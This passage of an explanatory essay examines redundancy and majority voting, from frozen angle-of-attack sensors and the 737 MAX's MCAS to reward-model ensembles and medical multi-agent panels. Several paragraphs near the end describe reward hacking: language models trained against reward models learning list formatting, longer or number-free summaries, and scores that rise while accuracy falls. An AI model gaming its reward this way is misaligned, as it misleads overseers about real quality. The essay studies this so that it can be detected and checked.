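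At about 32,000 feet, two of the three vanes stopped moving. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report gives their positions as 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, normal angles for cruising flight. Comparing the sensors would not have exposed the fault, because the two frozen vanes nearly agreed. Once the aircraft slowed down, the working sensor differed from the other two.

Near the end of the flight the crew decided to check the stall protections. The Airbus manual calls for at least 10,000 feet, but they began at about 4,000. The captain let the speed fall and pulled the nose up, waiting for the protections to take over. They never did, because the frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. The third sensor's correct reading set off the stall warning only at 99 knots, when the aircraft was already close to stalling.

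The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully to the nose-up position while the aircraft was slowing. The flight controls then switched to a basic mode without automatic trim, and the captain did not reset the trim by hand. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*.

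The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The investigators also found that the pilots had no training for this type of flight, had improvised the check at low altitude and did not understand what the aircraft was doing. On an ordinary flight, the same two sensors might have stayed frozen without anyone needing the protections.

Six years later, a similar fault occurred on an ordinary flight. Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 passengers, left Bilbao for Munich in the rain on 5 November 2014. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* records that one sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes after departure and a second stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. This time the stall protection activated when there was no danger of a stall, and the aircraft began to descend. The crew stopped the descent after about a minute, near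 27,000 feet, having lost 4,000 feet, according to an interim report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015). The protection remained active until the crew switched off two of the three units that process air data, and the flight landed safely.

The two flights had nearly the same fault with opposite effects. A frozen reading of about four degrees is much too low for an aircraft about to stall, but it can be too high for one in fast, level flight. The Lufthansa crew had to work out that the computers were wrong before they could escape by deliberately removing the false majority.

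### Spikes from one unit

A voter can also go wrong when two of its three sources are right. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one of the three units that supply flight data began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling, according to a bureau finding quoted by FlightGlobal. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes after the first.

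The ATSB had established in an interim report that the other two units worked correctly throughout, so a plain majority of the three would have been right. The fault was in the program that filtered the readings. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the bureau's explanation that the filter was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. According to the safety issues listed in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*, the unit's manufacturer had not identified such spikes when it analysed how the unit might fail. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

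### How often does voting save a flight?

Investigations like these are good evidence that a particular failure is possible, and they can trace how it happens in enough detail for engineers to prevent it. We can learn from Perpignan that sensors need covering before a wash without estimating a probability. But we can't learn from these reports how often voting works, because when one sensor fails and the computers correctly ignore it, the aircraft lands as usual and nobody opens an accident investigation. Counting only investigated flights would make redundancy look much worse than it is.

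Estimating how often redundancy works requires knowing how many sensors fail across a whole fleet and how often two fail alike on the same flight. After the Lufthansa incident, German investigators hoped to learn how probable such events were, according to Aviation Week's *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors*. The Qantas investigation got somewhat closer to an estimate, finding two other cases in which a unit behaved similarly without upsetting the aircraft, and only one pitch-down of this type in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

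Knight and Leveson explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean at most one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 35 times as long as the Airbus record, so even 28 million hours without an incident could not have confirmed that a system met the standard. Engineers have to calculate such small probabilities from the failure rates of the parts. If they assume that the parts fail independently, the calculated probability can be far too low, as it was for the students' programs.

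### One sensor and no vote

The Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler weakness, because its original MCAS software did not compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. MCAS could push the nose down when a reading was too high. According to a document published by the US Senate Commerce Committee, it relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly on that sensor's reading. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a false high reading from one sensor activated MCAS, although the second sensor gave a different reading. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

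The redesigned software compares the two sensors' readings and, if they differ by more than a set amount, switches off MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system for the remainder of the flight. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* gives the limit as 5.5 degrees, citing the FAA. MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the angle gets too high. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists another required change, an alert that tells the pilots when the sensors disagree, which had previously been part of an optional gauge.

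As with Dick's two computers, a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is right. Switching MCAS off is still an acceptable response, because the pilots can fly without it. An essential function would need a third sensor.

Comparing two sensors also doesn't catch an error if both are wrong by about the same amount. The frozen vanes on the XL Airways flight were 0.5 degrees apart and those on the Lufthansa flight 0.4 degrees, so a check with a limit of 5.5 degrees would have passed both pairs.

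## Rules for deciding when the components disagree

The redesigned MCAS can switch itself off when two sensors disagree because the pilots can fly without it. Few systems can shut off so harmlessly. When predictors disagree about a diagnosis or a steering command, the best response depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to find out more.

### When a review is worth its price

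Suppose three members vote on whether to act. The penalty is 100 for wrongly acting or wrongly doing nothing, and 4 for using a review that always finds the right answer. Before the vote, both answers are equally likely to be right. Each member is right 90% of the time, independently of the others.

If all three components agree, the odds that they are right are 729 to 1. The expected loss from following them is 100/730, or about 0.14, so a review isn't worth buying. After a two-to-one vote, the odds are only 9 to 1 and the expected loss is 10, so a review is worth buying. A review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is greater than the cost of the review divided by the cost of the mistake, a ratio of 4% here. In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters.

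Always following the majority would cost an average of 2.8 per question, reviewing every question would cost 4, and reviewing only the split votes would cost 1.2. Much of the benefit of having three members therefore comes from knowing which questions to check.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Expected loss from following the vote | Expected loss with a review | Better choice |
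|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.14 | 4 | Follow the vote |
| Two against one | 10 | 4 | Review |
| All say yes, 1% chance of a common fault | 1.5 | 4 | Follow the vote |
| All say yes, 5% chance of a common fault | 6.4 | 4 | Review |
| Two against one, reviewer wrong 5% of the time | 10 | 9 | Review, narrowly |
| Two against one, reviewer wrong 10% of the time | 10 | 14 | Follow the vote |
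| Two against one, waiting for the review costs 8 | 10 | 12 | Follow the vote |

The shared fault makes every member predict yes regardless of the truth. A unanimous yes needs review once the chance of this fault exceeds about 3%.

A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time is no better than a fourth member. If this reviewer sides with the dissenter, the vote is tied two to two, which is no reason to change the decision, so the review costs 4 and achieves nothing.

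Reviewing split votes and trusting unanimous ones can also be backwards. With Precrime's prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a suspect accused by a two-to-one vote has a 0.9% chance of being guilty. Leaving the suspect alone has an expected loss of 0.9, which is less than the loss from a review. A unanimous accusation raises the chance to 42%, so arresting and releasing the suspect are both very risky, and the vote needs a review.

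The real cost of a mistake is hard to estimate. In the radiology study by Farajiamiri and colleagues, raters judged how much harm each of 572 wrong answers could do. They rated 72% as moderately or highly severe, but agreed with each other barely more often than by chance. A rough estimate is often enough, though. With three independent members and a review cost of 4, the best policy for any mistake cost between 40 and about 2,900 is to follow unanimous votes and review split ones.

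### Six rules

A system also needs a rule for turning several answers into one decision, or into a request for help.

| Rule | Where it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the majority answer | Members are about equally accurate and have different weaknesses | Members that share a mistake outvote one that is right |
| Take the median, or middle number | One member may give a wildly wrong number | At least half the members are wrong in the same direction |
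| Follow the most cautious member | Missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm | False alarms multiply as members are added |
| Subtract a penalty for spread | A program must choose among many plans or answers | Plans that all members overrate get no penalty |
| Decline to answer when the spread is too wide | A good reviewer or a safe fallback is available in time | Unanimous mistakes go through |
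| Ask a further predictor built differently | The members may share a fault | The new predictor may be weak, or share the fault too |

If the third weather service from the first section reports 250 degrees instead of 25, the average of the three forecasts jumps to 96, while the median stays at 20. But the median doesn't help when most members are wrong together. On the XL Airways flight, the median would have been the reading of a frozen vane.

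Following the most cautious member means stopping if any member raises an alarm. With three independent members that each miss 10% of dangers and raise false alarms in 10% of safe cases, this rule misses only 0.1% of dangers but stops in 27% of safe cases. With ten members, it would stop in 65% of safe cases. If one case in ten is dangerous, stopping at any alarm beats a majority vote of three only when a missed danger is more than 81 times as bad as a false alarm.

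When the components produce scores, one rule is to subtract a penalty for spread from the average score. For example, three models of the world might give plan A scores of 8, 8 and 8, and plan B scores of 13, 10 and 4. Plan B has the higher average, 9, but its standard deviation is 3.7. Subtracting the whole standard deviation leaves B with 5.3, below A's 8, while subtracting only a fifth of it leaves B ahead with about 8.3. Engineers can set the size of the penalty sensibly only if they have compared past spreads with past errors.

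Engineers use such penalties when a program learns from recorded data and can't safely try out its plans. Khan and Šiljak describe two of these methods. MOPO subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from the reward that a plan is expected to earn. MOReL instead applies a cut-off, and ends a simulated run with a heavy penalty once it goes beyond the situations the model can predict reliably.

Neither a penalty nor a cut-off helps if the members make the same mistake. If all three models wrongly give plan C a score of 12, its scores have no spread and it beats both A and B. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, disagreement fell as errors rose, so a spread penalty would have shrunk when it should have grown. They also cite work by Berger and colleagues on another kind of world model, in which long imagined runs drifted towards states that the training data covered well. Disagreement shrank there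 even as the runs moved further from reality, and the models overestimated the reward wherever those states appeared to offer high rewards.

A program can decline to answer with a probability that rises as its models disagree more. In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described a program that does this while learning to imitate a person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and requests help with the remaining probability. If one model gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the program goes left 60% of the time, goes right 30% of the time and requests help the other 10%. If one model gives "left" 95% and "right" 5%, and the other gives the reverse, it requests help 90% of the time.

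Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the requests become rare as the program learns. They also proved a limit on how likely the program is to cause events that would have been very unlikely with the person in control. The proof assumes that one of the program's models of the person is correct, so it doesn't cover a program whose models all leave out the same thing.

### Why a different predictor is worth more than another copy

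In the earlier panel, all three members say yes and there is a 5% chance of a common fault. The chance of a mistake is 6.4%, which is too high to act without a review. Adding a fourth member of the same kind doesn't help. If it also says yes, the chance of a mistake rises slightly, to 6.9%, as in the paradox of unanimity.

Consulting a predictor that the fault can't affect can settle whether a case needs review. If this predictor is also right 90% of the time and predicts yes, the chance of a mistake falls to 0.8%, so no review is needed. A yes from a predictor that is right only 80% of the time would still reduce it to 1.7%. If the 90% predictor predicts no, the chance that yes is correct drops to 62%, and the case should go to review. If consulting this predictor costs 1, the expected loss is about 2.3, including the cost of reviews when it predicts no. Sending every unanimous yes straight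 to review would cost 4.

This works only if the new predictor doesn't share the fault. A model from another company may have learned from much the same data, so a predictor that uses different evidence is a safer choice. When a program writes code, for example, running the code is usually a better check than asking another model whether it looks right.

### Two systems and a human referee

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, tested one of the simplest referral rules. They paired a main system with a second one trained separately for the same task, and passed a case to a person when the two disagreed. The rule needs only the main system's output, so it can be used even when that system's internal workings are inaccessible.

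Their first test used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The main network mislabelled 25.2% of the photographs and the second mislabelled 29.0%. Combining their predictions lowered the error rate only to 24.4%. The networks disagreed on 23.3% of the photographs, and sending those to a person lowered the error rate to 10.7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen photographs would have lowered it to 19.3%. The researchers assumed that the person always labels correctly, so these two referral results are best cases.

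The main network was wrong on 62% of the photographs on which the two networks disagreed and on 14% of those on which they agreed. Sending only the disagreements to a person is the best policy when a review costs between 14% and 62% as much as a wrong label. If a review costs only 4% as much, a person should check every photograph. These networks are old and current ones make fewer mistakes, so both error rates would have to be measured for any new pair.

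In the second test, the main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues trained a network to steer using video from 420 hours of Autopilot driving, and compared its steering with Autopilot's over one-second windows. They used large differences to predict whether Autopilot would disengage, handing control back to the driver, within the next five seconds, and were right 90.4% of the time.

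The 90.4% figure is the system's accuracy on windows sampled evenly from periods around disengagements and from ordinary driving, not the share of dangerous situations it caught. Ordinary driving is far more common on the road. If 3% of driving time falls around a disengagement and the system is wrong 9.6% of the time in both kinds of period, more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Drivers also take back control for many reasons, so a disengagement doesn't always mean Autopilot made a mistake.

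The researchers installed the system in a car, where it displayed a warning less than a fifth of a second after the camera recorded the scene. The driver still has to look up, understand the problem and steer. At high speed, this can take too long for the referral to be useful, and it may be better for the car to slow down automatically while the driver takes over.

### Panels that judge many candidates

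Shared mistakes do more harm when a program searches for the answer that its scoring models rate highest. Engineers often train language models to produce answers that get high scores from a *reward model*, a network that has learned to score answers from people's preferences. The language model may learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of giving better answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

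Even without training, picking the highest score out of many tends to pick an answer that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate an upper limit on how much. If *v* is the variance of the judges' average error and *K* is the number of candidates, then, for errors without unusually heavy tails:

average overrating of the chosen answer ≤ √(2*v* ln *K*)

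Suppose there are 100 candidates and each judge's error is typically 1 point, leaving out any amount by which a judge overrates all candidates equally, since that wouldn't affect the choice. One judge may overrate the winner by up to 3.0 points on average. Five judges with independent errors reduce this limit to 1.4 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 2.4, and no number of judges can bring it below 2.1. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, each limit is about 41% higher.

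In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested several rules for combining the scores from a group of five reward models: the average, the median, the lowest score, and the average minus the standard deviation. In some groups, the models shared the same initial training on general text and differed only in the random seeds used for their final training on preferences. In others, the seeds for the initial training differed too.

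The choice of rule made little difference. Averaging the members' scores was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with small models on one task. How the members differed mattered more. In one test, the largest reward models were used, singly or in groups, to pick the best of many summaries. A separate, larger model rated the pick above an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a group whose members differed only in final training, and 90% for a group whose members differed from the start of training.

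None of the groups of reward models eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained to be helpful began to write about half their answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summarisation models trained for quality came to write summaries twice as long, and those trained for factual accuracy came to write short summaries that left out numbers. All the reward models in a group rewarded these habits, so a penalty for disagreement did not discourage them.

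Newer work reaches the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics with scores from several evaluators instead of one. The scores became smoother, but late in training they kept rising while the model's true accuracy fell, as they had with a single evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for reward models whose errors are unbiased. As the number of reward models grows, the trained model approaches the best achievable quality, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√*n*. The result doesn't extend to mistakes that the reward models share.

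Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can find mistakes that all the judges share without further assumptions or an outside check. Five scores of 8 look the same whether the answer deserves an 8 or it deserves a 5 and every judge is 3 points too generous.

### A correct minority in a medical panel

In some medical AI systems, several language-model agents play specialists such as a radiologist or surgeon, discuss a case, and pass their views to a coordinating agent that writes the answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases handled by six such systems.

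In one case, three agents disagreed about whether the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged on a scan. The radiology agent correctly classified them as enlarged, and noted that something might be pressing on the brain. The cardiology and internal medicine agents classified them as normal. The coordinating agent recorded the disagreement and noted that imaging expertise was relevant, but it wrongly chose "normal" because two of the three agents supported that answer.

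The audit found that a wrong consensus had overridden a correct minority in 5.1% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that the systems handled dissent badly, because three independent members who are each right 90% of the time will outvote a correct member on 2.7% of questions, and members who are each right 80% of the time will do so on 9.6%. Always following the dissenter would produce far more mistakes. In the brain scan case, the system's error was to take a majority vote when it had a specific warning and an image that could have confirmed it.

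Always deferring to the relevant specialist is also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues found that in 29% of cases, the coordinating agent had relied on an agent's role instead of checking its claims. On one pelvic scan, it followed the agent labelled "Radiology" against two others without examining the image again. An agent with a specialist's title may be the same language model as the other agents, with a different instruction.

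More discussion seldom provided an independent check. In 98% of cases, at least one agent repeated an earlier view without adding anything. The share of decisions that overrode a correct minority rose from about 4% in the first round to 17–19% in later rounds, though far fewer cases reached those rounds, and those that did were probably harder.

The percentages are approximate because another language model did the auditing. Medical experts checked a sample covering all ten kinds of failure in the study. They rejected about a quarter of the failures the model had reported and found a few it had missed.

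### Showing users the split

A doctor who sees only "normal" can't know that the radiology agent disagreed. A doctor deciding whether to order another scan needs that information to judge whether the scan is worth its cost. But a user who sees the disagreement may misinterpret it or find it confusing.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how 348 people used advice from one, three or five AI advisers. In most of the experiment, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They gave an answer, read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, and participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

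Participants' final answers on the income and dating tasks were about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate with three advisers than with one. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly between three advisers and one, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The table shows what participants did when they disagreed with the majority of three advisers.

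| Task | Switched when the majority was right: unanimous / split | Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

Seeing one of the three advisers disagree with the other two made people less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. Even so, when the advisers split, people's final answers were more accurate overall than their first ones.

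With five advisers, a four-to-one vote also improved people's accuracy on all three tasks, but a three-to-two vote didn't improve it significantly on any. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. Another possible reason is that a three-to-two vote is weak evidence, equivalent to one adviser's opinion at most if the advisers' errors are independent. Confusion probably played some part, though, because a two-to-one vote is equally weak by that measure but did help. Participants' confidence also fell after most close votes, which is sensible if those votes are weak evidence.

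The experiment showed people the advisers' verdicts and reasons, but not how often similar votes had been right. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three ways of presenting a panel's answer: the separate verdicts, the verdicts with the margin and an estimated confidence, and a single combined answer with the full panel available on request. In each case the system would explain how much disagreement to expect even from good advisers. They haven't yet tested these options on users. They also recommend keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible, even when the system gives one combined answer.

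That last recommendation makes sense based solely on the harm an error could do. If a two-to-one vote leaves a 10% chance that a patient has a dangerous condition, reporting only "normal" hides a risk that most patients would want investigated. For a harmless choice, such as which of two films to recommend, there is no need to report the same split.

### What to record and test

A system should keep the dissenting answer and its reasons. A reviewer can use the radiology agent's remark that something might be pressing on the brain to decide where to look, but can't do that with a record of "two votes to one". Reasons can also expose a false agreement. In another case from the medical audit, three agents chose the same answer about cancer of the oesophagus but relied on incompatible rules for classifying lymph nodes. The coordinating agent dismissed the differences as terminology, and the shared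 answer was wrong.

Keeping dissents is of little use unless someone compares them with what happened later, which Precrime seems not to have done. An operator should record the outcome for each pattern of votes, including who dissented. Three members can produce eight patterns on a yes-or-no question, and two different two-to-one splits may deserve very different levels of confidence. If the radiology agent's lone objections about scans are right half the time, they should trigger a review, even if lone objections from the other agents seldom do. These records go out of date when someone replaces a member or the cases change.

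A random sample of unanimous answers should also go to reviewers. If they review only disagreements, the operator will gradually learn how often split votes are right but will never discover a mistake that all the members share. With the costs used earlier, a unanimous answer is safe to follow if it is wrong less than 4% of the time. If 75 randomly chosen unanimous answers all pass a reliable review, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below that level. The reviews would cost 300 in total, as much as three mistakes.

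Afrin and Shihab show that if an operator tests several judges for shared errors by comparing them with one stronger judge, the stronger judge's random mistakes look exactly like an error that all the others share. They suggest using two checks whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies the answer exactly and a judge from outside the panel. An apparent shared error is much more likely to be real if it shows up against both checks.
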